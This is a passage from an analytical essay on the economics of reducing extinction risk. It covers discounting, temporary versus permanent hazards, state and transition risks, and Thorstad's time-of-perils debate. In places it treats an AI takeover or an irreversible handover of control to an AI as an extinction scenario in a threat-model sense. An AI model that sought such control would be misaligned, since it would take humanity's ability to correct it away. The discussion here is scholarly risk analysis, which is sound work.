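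Karp and Tsur also replace the constant ρ with a rate of pure time preference that falls with distance into the future, from 3% a year at present to 1% thirty years ahead and eventually to zero. They use this form of hyperbolic discounting because many people care more about their own generation than about the next, yet hardly distinguish between the tenth generation from now and the eleventh.

This kind of discounting makes successive generations disagree. People in 2026 apply a low rate when they compare 2126 with 2127, so they want people in 2126 to make sacrifices for their successors. But people in 2126 will apply a rate of 3% to the same choice. Since the present generation cannot bind later ones, Karp and Tsur treat the problem as a game in which each generation chooses between full effort and none, given what it expects its successors to do.

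Those expectations can determine the outcome. If later generations will hold the hazard steady, any increase today will last as long as civilization does, so preventing it is worth a lot. But if they will do nothing, the hazard will climb towards its maximum anyway, and restraint today only delays it. Effort now is therefore worth more when people expect effort later. Over some range of costs, permanent effort and permanent inaction are both equilibria, meaning that each generation acts in its own best interest given what the others do. In part of that range, there are also equilibria in which people wait a while before making an effort.

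In Karp and Tsur's numerical example, a catastrophe permanently destroys 20% of income, and η is 2. The hazard starts at about 0.01% a year, and its maximum corresponds to a 50% chance of catastrophe per century. Under business as usual, the chance of a catastrophe within the first hundred years is 15.3%. With full effort, it is about 1% (the paper gives 0.5%, but the starting hazard implies 1%). The table converts their results into shares of world output.

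| Growth rate | Full effort is the better policy if it costs less than | Permanent effort is an equilibrium if it costs less than | Permanent inaction is an equilibrium if effort costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

The "better" policy here is the one that the generation alive at the start would choose if it could impose either on everyone who comes later. If growth is 1% and full effort costs 3% of output, full effort is better, but the world may still do nothing because each generation expects the next to do nothing. At 2% growth, full effort is better but can never be an equilibrium if it costs between 1.1% and 1.2% of output. Conversely, at 1% growth, a policy that costs 3.5% of output is too expensive by the same standard, yet generations might keep paying for it because each expects the others to.

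Karp and Tsur conclude that ways of committing later generations to a policy would be valuable. This conclusion depends on the falling rate of time preference, not just on the irreversible hazard. If ρ were constant, successive generations would rank the available plans the same way, and the present one would have no reason to constrain later ones.

Faster growth makes people less willing to pay for prevention in this example, but it brings the end of emissions forward in Tsur and Zemel's model. The results differ because the papers make different assumptions about the loss from a catastrophe and the cost of preventing it. Karp and Tsur's catastrophe takes a fixed share of income, so when η is above 1, richer victims lose less wellbeing. Their cost of prevention is also a share of income and grows with the economy, whereas the savings from burning cheap fuel in Tsur and Zemel's model are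 bounded. Tsur and Zemel's assumption about the loss fits human extinction better, but that doesn't settle whether the cost of preventing extinction would stay bounded.

Michielsen finds a similar problem of expectations, but his generations disagree for a different reason. They discount future consumption but consider a catastrophe equally bad whenever it happens. Each generation therefore wants later ones to consume less to reduce the risk, but those later generations give their own consumption more weight than earlier generations did. Michielsen describes the catastrophe as a self-fulfilling prophecy when the pollutant is plentiful and the economy will continue to need it. A generation that expects its successors to pollute regardless sees no point in polluting less itself.

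The result changes when the polluting resource is scarce. Later generations can then do only limited damage, and early ones can lower peak pollution by using less of the resource at the start, which gives nature more time to remove the pollution. In one of Michielsen's numerical examples, the first generation emits less when it cannot control later generations' emissions than when it can.

### Aversion to risk over the whole future

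The planners in these climate models, apart from Michielsen's, judge an uncertain future by its expected total discounted wellbeing. With ρ at zero, such a planner is indifferent between a civilization certain to last another 100 years and a coin toss between 200 years and immediate extinction. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, point out that this planner is risk-neutral even when the risk is extinction, and ask what changes if the planner prefers the certain 100 years.

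Their alternative planner has no pure time preference. She adds up the wellbeing of all the years before the catastrophe, which gives a total W, and then values the result at

(1 − e^(−εW))/ε

The number ε measures her aversion to risk over the whole history of civilization. As W grows, each extra year adds less to this value, so she fears a very short history more than she welcomes a very long one. With ε at 0.01 and one unit of wellbeing per year, she would value the coin toss only as much as 57 years for certain.

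This planner still discounts. If a catastrophe comes soon, the people alive now will be among the few who ever benefited from civilization, so she wants them to live well. When wellbeing and the hazard are constant, her discount rate is h + εu, while the standard planner's is ρ + h. If εu equals ρ, the two rates are identical. Both planners then build up the same amount of capital in the long run, and nobody could tell them apart by looking at interest rates.

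They differ in what they would pay to reduce the hazard. To the standard planner, survival is worth u/(ρ + h), as before. To the risk-averse planner it is worth u/h, as if ρ were zero. The ratio between the two is

1 + ρ/h

With ρ at 1.5%, the risk-averse planner would pay 2.5 times as much as the standard planner for a small cut in the hazard if the hazard is 1% a year, 16 times as much if it is 0.1%, and 151 times as much if it is 0.01%. The standard planner would pay less because she discounts out of impatience, which lowers the value of survival along with everything else in the future. The risk-averse planner discounts because she fears an early catastrophe, and that fear gives her little reason to pay less to prevent one.

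To see how much this matters for policy, Bommier and colleagues fitted both planners to an economy based on DICE, the climate model of the economist William Nordhaus, with ρ at 1.5%. When the hazard is fixed, the two planners choose almost the same paths for consumption and capital. They then let the hazard depend on the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. In their low-risk case, three times the pre-industrial stock adds 0.01% a year to a background hazard of 0.001%. In their high-risk case, it adds 1% a year. The catastrophe reduces consumption to about $1,000 per person a year, 85% below its starting level.

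| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard planner | Never switches to cleaner technology; carbon stays close to business as usual | Does not change technology at first; hazard reaches about 0.02% a year by 2100 |
| Risk-averse planner | Begins to use cleaner technology after 15 model periods; carbon never reaches double the pre-industrial stock (about 1,200 billion tonnes) | Diverts about 40% of output to cutting emissions at once; consumption and carbon stay at or below 2010 levels |

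The standard planner's path in the high-risk case is close to the risk-averse planner's path in the low-risk case, so in this calibration, changing the planner's attitude to risk affects policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100. The severity of the catastrophe matters about as much. When Bommier and colleagues lower consumption after the catastrophe to about $10 a year, which they associate with human extinction, both planners become far stricter, and each treats the low risk roughly as she treated the high risk before.

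The hundredfold figure depends heavily on ρ, because the ratio 1 + ρ/h shrinks as ρ does. At the *Stern Review*'s rate of 0.1%, the two planners choose nearly the same policy, mainly because the standard planner becomes stricter. So the choice between them matters most to people who take ρ from market interest rates. Someone who gives future wellbeing almost full weight on moral grounds already has reason to favor a policy nearly as strict as a risk-averse planner would choose.

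It is also debatable whether a government should be risk-averse in this way. Such a government would rather lose half the population for certain than take an even chance of losing everyone or no one. Bommier and colleagues cite several writers who find that preference natural. They also cite the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who would defend the opposite preference on grounds of equality, because the gamble treats everyone alike while the certain loss kills some people and leaves others unharmed. Bommier and colleagues do not say which view is right. They object only to ignoring the question because the standard formula is easier to work with.

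## How much does it matter whether the risk is temporary or permanent?

Two planners who agree on this year's risk of extinction can still put very different values on reducing it if they disagree about how long the risk will last. At 1% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving a risk that ends after 20 years, but extinction is certain eventually if the risk never falls. Climate economists have mostly studied hazards that last for generations, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for so long. The danger from AI could last as long, or it could end within a few years.

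### Four forms of hazard

The simplest form is a single gamble. Society does something once, such as handing control of vital systems to an AI, and with probability p everybody dies. If the future is worth V₁ after a success, then just before the gamble it is worth

V = (1 − p)V₁

If the gamble is T years away and the hazard is h₁ both before and after it, the future is worth

V = V₁(1 − p·e^(−(ρ+h₁)T))

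A distant gamble lowers V by less than a near one, partly because the planner discounts for delay and partly because humanity may not survive long enough to take it.

A hazard can also stay high for a limited period. Suppose it is h for T years and then drops to h₁. With constant flow utility u,

V = u(1 − e^(−(ρ+h)T))/(ρ + h) + e^(−(ρ+h)T) × u/(ρ + h₁)

The left-hand term is wellbeing during the dangerous years. The right-hand term is the value of everything after them, discounted for delay and for the chance of extinction before then. If the hazard is permanent, T is infinite and the formula reduces to the familiar u/(ρ + h).

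With u = 1 and ρ = 1%, a permanent hazard of 1% a year makes the future worth 50 years of present wellbeing. If the hazard drops to 0.01% after 20 years, the future is worth 82.9 years. The risk over those first 20 years totals 18%, and taking it all at once today would make the future worth 81.1 years. The value of the future therefore depends much more on whether the danger ends than on how the risk is spread over the 20 years.

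Finally, a hazard can persist because of past choices, as in Karp and Tsur's climate model, where effort stops the hazard from rising but cannot bring it back down. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies. There is no general formula for this kind of hazard, because V depends on everything society has done so far and will do later. In the simplest case, one action permanently adds a to the hazard and lowers V from u/(ρ + h) to u/(ρ + h + a). With ρ and h at 1%, permanently adding 0.1 percentage points loses 2.4 years of wellbeing. Adding the same amount for one year loses about 0.05 years, so the permanent increase is almost fifty times as bad.

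### What a temporary cut is worth

Suppose the hazard is permanent and a safety measure lowers it by a small amount Δ, but only for T years. Each year the measure saves ΔV in expectation. Discounted at ρ + h, T years of such savings add up to

ΔV(1 − e^(−(ρ+h)T))/(ρ + h)

A permanent cut of the same size is worth ΔV/(ρ + h) to first order, which means leaving out the correction for the change in the discount rate. The temporary cut therefore captures the share

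1 − e^(−(ρ+h)T)

of the permanent gain. The table gives this share for three discount rates.

| | 5 years of protection | 20 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1%, h = 1% | 9.5% | 33% | 86% |
| ρ = 0.1%, h = 1% | 5.4% | 20% | 67% |
| ρ = 0.1%, h = 0.22% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 27% |

A planner with a lower discount rate places more value on any cut in extinction risk, whether temporary or permanent. But a temporary cut is worth a smaller fraction of a permanent one to her, because more of the permanent cut's value comes after the temporary cut would have ended.

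For a large cut we have to recompute V. Take u = 1, with ρ and h both at 1%, and halve the hazard:

- Halving it for ever gains 16.7, as calculated earlier.
- Halving it for 20 years, after which it returns to 1%, raises V from 50 to 54.3, a gain of 4.3.
- Halving it for 20 years, when it will be 0.01% after year 20 in any case, raises V from 82.9 to 90.6, a gain of 7.8.

Each of the two 20-year measures raises the chance of surviving 20 years from 82% to 90% and adds about 0.8 years' worth of wellbeing within that period. The rest of the gain comes from the people who live afterwards, and is 3.5 years' worth if they face a hazard of 1% a year and 7.0 if they face 0.01%.

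The difference is much larger for a patient planner. At ρ = 0.1%, she gains 8.6 by halving the hazard for 20 years if the danger then returns, and 77.6 if it doesn't. She would gain slightly less than that, 75.8, by halving a permanent hazard forever. Twenty years of protection can therefore be worth more than permanent protection if the world is safe afterward, because permanent protection only reduces a hazard that never ends.

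### Safety now and safety later

The same example shows that safety in one period raises the value of safety in another. The table gives V at ρ = 1%.

| | 1% a year after year 20 | 0.01% a year after year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year until year 20 | 50.0 | 82.9 |
| 0.5% a year until year 20 | 54.3 | 90.6 |

Early safety alone adds 4.3 and later safety alone adds 32.9, but the two together add 40.6. The extra 3.5 arises because each measure makes the other more valuable. Preventing a catastrophe in 2035 achieves more if another doesn't follow in 2060, and safety in 2060 helps only if civilization survived 2035.

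If humanity faces two gambles, each with a 20% chance of extinction, it survives both with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Removing either one raises that to 80%, a gain of 16 percentage points. Removing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 36 points, which is four more than the two separate gains combined. The extra four points are the chance that both gambles would have gone wrong, in which case removing only one would not have prevented extinction in the long run.

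Expectations about the future therefore affect what is worth doing today, as they did in Karp and Tsur's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a similar link with economic growth. If people expect faster growth later, the future becomes more valuable, so the best policy is to accept less risk today, even before the growth makes anyone richer. Their result applies to technology that is dangerous to possess. If growth itself adds to the danger, faster growth does not necessarily make the future more valuable.

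This complementarity holds between measures that act in different periods. Two measures that act in the same year can reduce each other's benefit. For example, if each halves the remaining hazard, the first cuts a 1% hazard by 0.5 percentage points and the second cuts it by only another 0.25. An argument for spreading safety effort over time therefore doesn't necessarily support doing more of everything at once.

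### How long the hazard lasts and how long the protection lasts

A danger and the safety measure against it can last for different lengths of time. Research prompted by a brief danger can stay useful forever, while protection against a permanent danger may last only a few years before a new government cancels the budget. The table shows the gain from halving the hazard in each combination, at ρ = 1%.

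| | Hazard stays at 1% | Hazard drops to 0.01% after year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection lasts 20 years | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Protection lasts for ever | 16.7 | 8.1 |

Permanent protection is worth almost four times as much as 20 years of protection if the danger is permanent, but hardly more if the danger passes after 20 years. So the belief that AI risk is temporary raises the value of temporary protection and lowers the value of permanent protection. Whether safety is worth more under one view than the other depends on how long the protection lasts.

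A lasting fix might be a technical method that reliably makes AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Once researchers have found it, later developers can use it without paying for the discovery again. Other measures, such as monitoring computer centres or guarding a model against theft, protect people only while somebody keeps paying for them. In the example with a permanent hazard, society should be willing to make a one-off sacrifice of up to 16.7 years of wellbeing for a lasting fix, or to give up as much as 25% of its wellbeing every year for protection that lasts only as long as the sacrifice continues. If the danger ends after 20 years, society should be willing to give up as much as 45% a year until then, because there is more future wellbeing to protect. These percentages are high because the hazard is high, at 1%, and the measure halves it.

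Most measures fall somewhere between a permanent fix and a yearly subscription. Suppose a measure has a chance λ per year of ceasing to work, perhaps because the technology changes or because people stop enforcing a rule. If the hazard is permanent, a small cut is then worth

ΔV/(ρ + h + λ)

The lapse rate λ acts like additional discounting, as the natural decay of greenhouse gases did in the carbon tax formula. With ρ + h at 2%, a lapse rate of 2% a year halves the value of the measure, and a rate of 10% reduces it by five-sixths.

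Technical solutions can lapse too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that safety researchers can't yet study the systems that will matter most, because nobody knows which algorithms will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expects moderate safety progress until such a system exists, very rapid progress for weeks or months while researchers can study it before release, and then diminishing returns. This schedule is an assumption of his model, not a measurement. If it is right, some of today's research will have a high λ, and a short pause just before release would be unusually productive.

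Recurring costs also depend on whether several projects can share the same protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of testing wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the danger from every biology laboratory at once. Safety equipment, by contrast, has to be bought for each laboratory. Similarly, AI projects can share an evaluation method that works on any model, but a team that examines models by hand has to repeat the work for each new one.

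### State risks and transition risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so the total risk grows with the time spent there. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If we have no means of deflecting them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029. The total step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no general presumption for or against delay.

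Trammell and Aschenbrenner count knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons as a state risk, and a frontier virology laboratory or the creation of an AI with unknown but immediate effects as transition risks. In their model, the hazard from transitions is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If progress doubles in speed and safety policy stays the same, the yearly hazard rises by a factor of 2^ζ, but society spends half as long on each stage, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Doubling the speed halves the total risk when ζ = 0, which is pure state risk, and leaves it unchanged when ζ = 1. When ζ = 2, the total doubles because experiments are more dangerous when they happen close together.

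A permanent halt ends transition risk but keeps society in its present state forever, with whatever hazard that state carries.

The two kinds of risk often have to be traded against each other. Suppose a single transition kills everyone with probability p but otherwise lowers the permanent hazard from h to h₁. If flow utility is the same before and after, taking the gamble at once is better than never taking it when

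p < (h − h₁)/(ρ + h)

If h is 0.1% and h₁ is 0.01%, the acceptable risk is 90% when ρ is zero and 8.2% when ρ is 1%. A planner with no pure time preference will accept a very high risk to escape a permanent hazard, because remaining exposed to it eventually leads to extinction anyway.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. In his basic model, launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life if the chance of disaster were below 97%. That figure does not apply to h, because Bostrom counts only people who are alive now and the hazard he wants to escape is mostly ageing, which leaves the average person another 40 years to live. A planner who also counts future generations would leave out most of that hazard, since births replace deaths, and would accept only a much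 smaller chance of disaster.

The choice is rarely between launching AGI now and never launching it. For a planner who cares only about survival, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful transition by a larger proportion than the year's background hazard lowers it. If a year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%, a relative increase of 1.25%, waiting is worthwhile when the background hazard is 0.1%. Bostrom adds that this hazard may rise just as AGI comes within reach, because systems slightly short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or help to trigger a major war, which would favour a shorter wait.

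People disagree about how dangerous it is to wait. *Superintelligence* treats the state risks of the world before advanced AI as low relative to the risk of the transition, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book. The post also reports an objection. Astronomers can see about 10²² stars but no sign of another civilization, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads through space must be very hard to pass. If that step is still ahead of us, it is probably not an AI takeover, since we would also expect to see an AI that spread through space. Other dangers, including ones nobody has thought of, would then deserve more concern. The objection is weak evidence about the next century, since the hard step may be the origin of life, and an AI could destroy a civilization without colonizing the galaxy.

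### Which dangers from AI are temporary?

A single handover of control is the clearest example of a transition risk. If people give a very capable AI power that they cannot take back, the result depends mainly on whether its goals are acceptable at that moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls a sudden catastrophe like this "decisive". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage" that humanity could get through to reach a safer period.

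Bostrom concedes that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances and deployments, but he thinks a model with a single launch still captures the main considerations. That seems right if the series eventually ends. If companies keep releasing systems that are each dangerous in a new way, the risk accumulates as it would under a permanent hazard. Four releases a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, amount to a hazard of about 0.4% a year and an 18% chance of extinction within 50 years. A safety method that works for only one generation of models would then have to be replaced repeatedly.

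Even a short series of risks can be worse than one larger risk. *Superintelligence 27* discusses the possibility that people first learn to run copies of human brains on computers and develop other forms of advanced AI later. The first step might be safer than going straight to AI, but the second would still follow. If the two steps carried risks of 10% and 15%, the total risk would be 23.5%, more than that of a single transition with a risk of 20%.

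Misuse is more like a state risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for malicious people to cause a catastrophe. Even after a model has been released safely, that danger lasts as long as such people can use the model and society lacks a defence, and every further release can add to it. The hazard may then depend on past choices, as it did in the climate models because of greenhouse gases. The "accumulative" catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also build up over time instead of arriving in one decisive event.

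The main disagreement is whether solving the transition would also remove these lasting dangers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against an "all or nothing" view on which everything depends on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Forethought accepts that aligned superintelligence would solve some of the later problems, but not all.

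Suppose humanity faces both a 10% gamble today and a permanent misuse hazard of 0.1% a year. At ρ = 1%, removing the gamble gains 9.1 years of wellbeing and permanently removing the hazard gains 8.2, so the two deserve similar attention. At ρ = 0.1%, removing the gamble gains 50 years and permanently removing the hazard gains 450. But the 450-year gain requires permanent protection. If the protection lasts only 20 years and the hazard then returns, the gain is about 9 years, and removing the gamble is again worth more.

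## Does a higher risk make safety worth more or less?

A higher risk of extinction gives safety measures more to prevent, but it also shortens the future that they protect. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high risk makes prevention less valuable, unless the danger will soon pass. Campaigners for safety usually stress the size of the danger, and most people would take a high risk as a reason to spend more on prevention. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) by 2100 at one in six. Participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date.

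### The value of one safer century

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord set out in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014). Nobody discounts for delay, so ρ is zero. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount v, and every century carries the same chance p of extinction. If people survive this century, they gain v and then face exactly the same prospects as before, so

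V = (1 − p)(v + V)

which gives V = v(1 − p)/p. At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a safety measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fp. Survival is worth v + V, which equals v/p, so the gain is

fp × v/p = fv

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, a gain of half a century. Halving a risk of 2% adds only one point, but the future is then worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same.

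Even perfect safety this century gains only v, the value of one extra century, because people face the same dangers at the end of it as at the start. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth. With eight billion people alive, a trillionth of a century's wellbeing is less than one year of one person's life, and the same effort might do more good by lifting a few people out of poverty.

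Ord called the value of reducing risk in this model "large, but not overwhelming". *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) quotes his explanation that "there is no sweet spot" between a high risk, which leaves little future to save, and a low risk, which leaves little danger to remove.

Sittler also shows how people arrive at much larger numbers. They often multiply the value of a vast, successful future by the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe. This is correct if they calculate that chance from the risk over all time, but they can easily use this century's risk by mistake. Removing a 20% risk this century then seems to secure a fifth of everything humanity could ever achieve, although in Ord's model the next century is just as dangerous.

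### Half the risk or one percentage point?

The cancellation assumes that a safety measure removes a fixed proportion of the risk. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, a higher risk makes it less valuable. In Thorstad's version of the model, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% gains 0.05 centuries, while cutting it from 2% to 1% gains 0.5.

A positive ρ changes the result for proportional cuts. If the hazard is h a year, cutting it by a fraction f for one year gains approximately

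fhu/(ρ + h)

When h is much larger than ρ, this is close to fu, the one-year version of Thorstad's fv. When h is much smaller than ρ, it is close to fhu/ρ, so doubling the risk doubles the value of the same proportional cut. The table gives the gain in years of present wellbeing for u = 1 and ρ = 1%.

| Hazard per year | Halve it for one year | Cut it by 0.05 percentage points for one year |
|---|---|---|
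| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.005 |

Someone who discounts at 1% a year for delay alone, and thinks the annual risk of extinction is well below that, is therefore right to feel that a higher risk makes a proportional cut in it more urgent. Her discounting already gives the distant future little weight, so the added risk hardly lowers the value of the future that the cut would protect.

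Whether to measure a cut in risk proportionally or absolutely depends on how safety spending works. Suppose ten laboratories could each cause extinction, and a grant makes one of them safe. If all ten become twice as dangerous, the grant still removes a tenth of the hazard, so the cut is proportional. If ten more laboratories open instead, the grant removes the same number of percentage points as before, which is now a twentieth of the total. An evaluation method that every AI company can use is closer to a proportional cut, while a guard on one company's computers is closer to an absolute one.

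Ord preferred proportional cuts because removing a percentage point should be much harder when few remain. He also thought the gain of half a century from halving this century's risk matched the sacrifice involved, since people might have to give up new technologies or accept much stronger surveillance.

### Better centuries and lasting protection

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because there could be more people, with better lives. Thorstad lets the value of the Nth century grow in proportion to N, N² or N³. Cubic growth might describe a civilization that settles space in all directions at a constant speed. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, as a multiple of the present century's value.

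| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 60.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 | 73,505 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 | 75 million |

Growth raises the value of safety at every level of risk, but it raises it most when the risk is low, because people must live long enough to benefit from the growth. Under quadratic growth, raising the risk from 0.2% to 20% a century cuts the value of the same safety measure by a factor of about 10,000. Thorstad also doubts that cubic growth is realistic. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually, and at high risk, growth would matter only if a civilization began expanding soon.

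With exponential growth, the result depends on whether growth outpaces the risk. If value grows by 10% a century and the risk is 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth only about 0.2 centuries. If growth more than makes up for the risk, the expected value of the future has no limit. Sittler notes that exponential growth cannot continue forever because of physical limits. Thorstad calculates that if income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

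The cap of one century also assumes that later centuries resemble ours. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepted that constant risk weakens the case for safety but thought the case remained strong because each century could be worth so much. Suppose every century after this one is worth a thousand times as much as ours. A 10% cut in this century's risk then gains the value of about 80 present centuries if the risk is 20%, and about 100 if it is 0.1%. The level of risk still makes little difference, but the cut is worth hundreds of times more than in Ord's model.

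Safety measures can also last longer than a century. Removing all risk for N centuries gains N centuries, by the same reasoning as before. If a measure cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, it gains

f/(1 − f) × v/p

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. If the risk is 0.2%, the same cuts are worth about 56 and 4,500 centuries. Ord thinks some measures could have such lasting effects, because lessons from nuclear arms control may apply to later weapons and stable institutions could deal with new dangers as they appear. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

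With ρ above zero, the gain from a permanent proportional cut first rises with the hazard and then falls. It is

u/(ρ + (1 − f)h) − u/(ρ + h)

and it is largest at

h = ρ/√(1 − f)

If ρ is 1%, permanently halving the hazard is worth most when the hazard is about 1.4% a year, where it gains 17.2 years of wellbeing. It gains 4.3 years at a hazard of 0.1%, because there is little to remove, and 7.6 years at 10%, because the remaining 5% hazard still ends civilization after about twenty years on average. If ρ is zero, a permanent proportional cut is always worth more when the hazard is lower.

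### The time of perils

Most of these limits do not apply under the "time of perils" hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea. He imagined that civilizations on many planets acquire the power to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control it while others die out.

Thorstad models a period of N dangerous centuries, starting with this one, each with a risk p. Afterwards the risk drops to q, and the future is worth V_safe = v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

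fv[1 − (1 − p)^N] + fp(1 − p)^(N−1) × V_safe

The term before the plus sign is the extra wellbeing during the dangerous period, which cannot exceed fv. The second term is the extra wellbeing from the safe period. In it, fp is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − p)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and V_safe is what people gain by reaching the safe period. The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut when the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

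| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.) Safety is therefore worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do all she can to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and should try to enjoy the days she has.

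The formula also shows when a higher risk makes safety more valuable. If the danger ends with this century, a proportional cut gains fp(v + V_safe), so doubling the risk doubles the gain. If the danger lasts longer, a higher p also makes people less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. The main part of the gain is largest when p = 1/N, which is 50% for two dangerous centuries and 10% for ten. A higher risk after the dangerous period always lowers the value of safety now. We therefore can't tell from this century's risk alone whether pessimism strengthens or weakens the case for safety, since someone who is pessimistic about the next few decades may be optimistic about the time after them.

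Very large values also require ρ to be close to zero. If ρ is 1% a year and flow utility stays constant, even a perfectly safe future is worth only 100 years of present wellbeing. This is why V rose only from 50 to 82.9 in the earlier example, where the hazard fell to almost nothing after 20 years.

### Will the danger pass?

If the hazard stays above some positive level forever, extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that anyone who thinks the hazard is high today can hope for a long future only if this is a time of perils. But this does not make the time-of-perils hypothesis likely, and they agree with Thorstad that its supporters have mostly asserted it without a strong defence.

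Pessimists say the risk is high today because new technology gives people more power to destroy themselves. Thorstad points out that this reason seems to count against them, since future technology will probably give people more power still, and the risk should then rise. Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a discovery that ends civilization. If the urn never runs out, every draw adds some danger, however well people have learned to handle earlier discoveries. Sittler notes that even with a risk of only one in a million per century, the chance of surviving for a billion years would be about e^(−10), or 0.005%.

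One answer is that humanity will run out of new technologies to invent. Ord suggested that humanity might reach technological maturity, when it has developed and survived every possible major technology. That would end the danger from new inventions, though not necessarily from old ones. Sittler adds that reaching maturity might be very hard. If it takes 500 technologies and each carries a 1% risk, the chance of getting there is about 0.7%.

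Ord and Sagan also hope that humanity will become wiser. In Ord's view, civilization can acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity even if individuals do not change much. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why this should happen soon or how it would reduce risk enough. He takes the example of unity, which might lead governments to act on behalf of everyone. A government whose country holds 5% of the world's population would then have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. For India and China, which each hold more than 15%, the increase would be smaller. Even if the risk fell twentyfold, from 20% a century to 1%, the table shows that this later risk would be too high for safety to have enormous value.

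Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. Most of the one in six he estimates for all risks comes from dangers that people create, above all engineered diseases and AI. Thorstad thinks an AI able to take over the Earth would probably also be able to reach a colony on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, because nothing travels faster than light, but people will not build them for many millennia. At a 20% risk per century, humanity would almost certainly be extinct by then.

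Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue on economic grounds that richer societies will choose to buy much more safety. Thorstad, responding to an earlier version of this argument, objects that governments may not choose well, because each country would prefer others to pay for protecting the world. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids, for example, because people could use the same methods to steer one towards the Earth.

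Some of Thorstad's critics think his argument requires too much certainty that the danger will last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique on the EA Forum, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't, and puts the chance at 1% or more. A 1% chance of lasting ten million centuries adds 100,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, far more than the four expected under a constant risk of 20% per century. Sittler replies that the estimate should depend on what causes the risk. If a few dangers, such as pandemics and wars between great powers, account for most of it, then surviving for a thousand centuries would be strong evidence that people had dealt with them, and the risk should fall over time. If each new technology brings its own danger, humanity would have to survive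 millions of separate dangers to last a billion years, and a very low probability is reasonable.

In a reply to a comment on his post, Thorstad concedes that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can give safety astronomical value under many assumptions. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose the danger would end with this century, the safe future would last a billion years, and each century would be worth the same as ours. A one-in-a-million chance of this adds only 0.2 centuries to the value of a 10% cut in a 20% risk, whereas a 1% chance adds 2,000. The smaller chance gives an astronomical figure only if later centuries are also worth far more than this one. Thorstad describes his argument as one of several that each reduce the value of the future by some orders of magnitude, and he does not claim that it alone defeats the view that the distant future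 should dominate our decisions.

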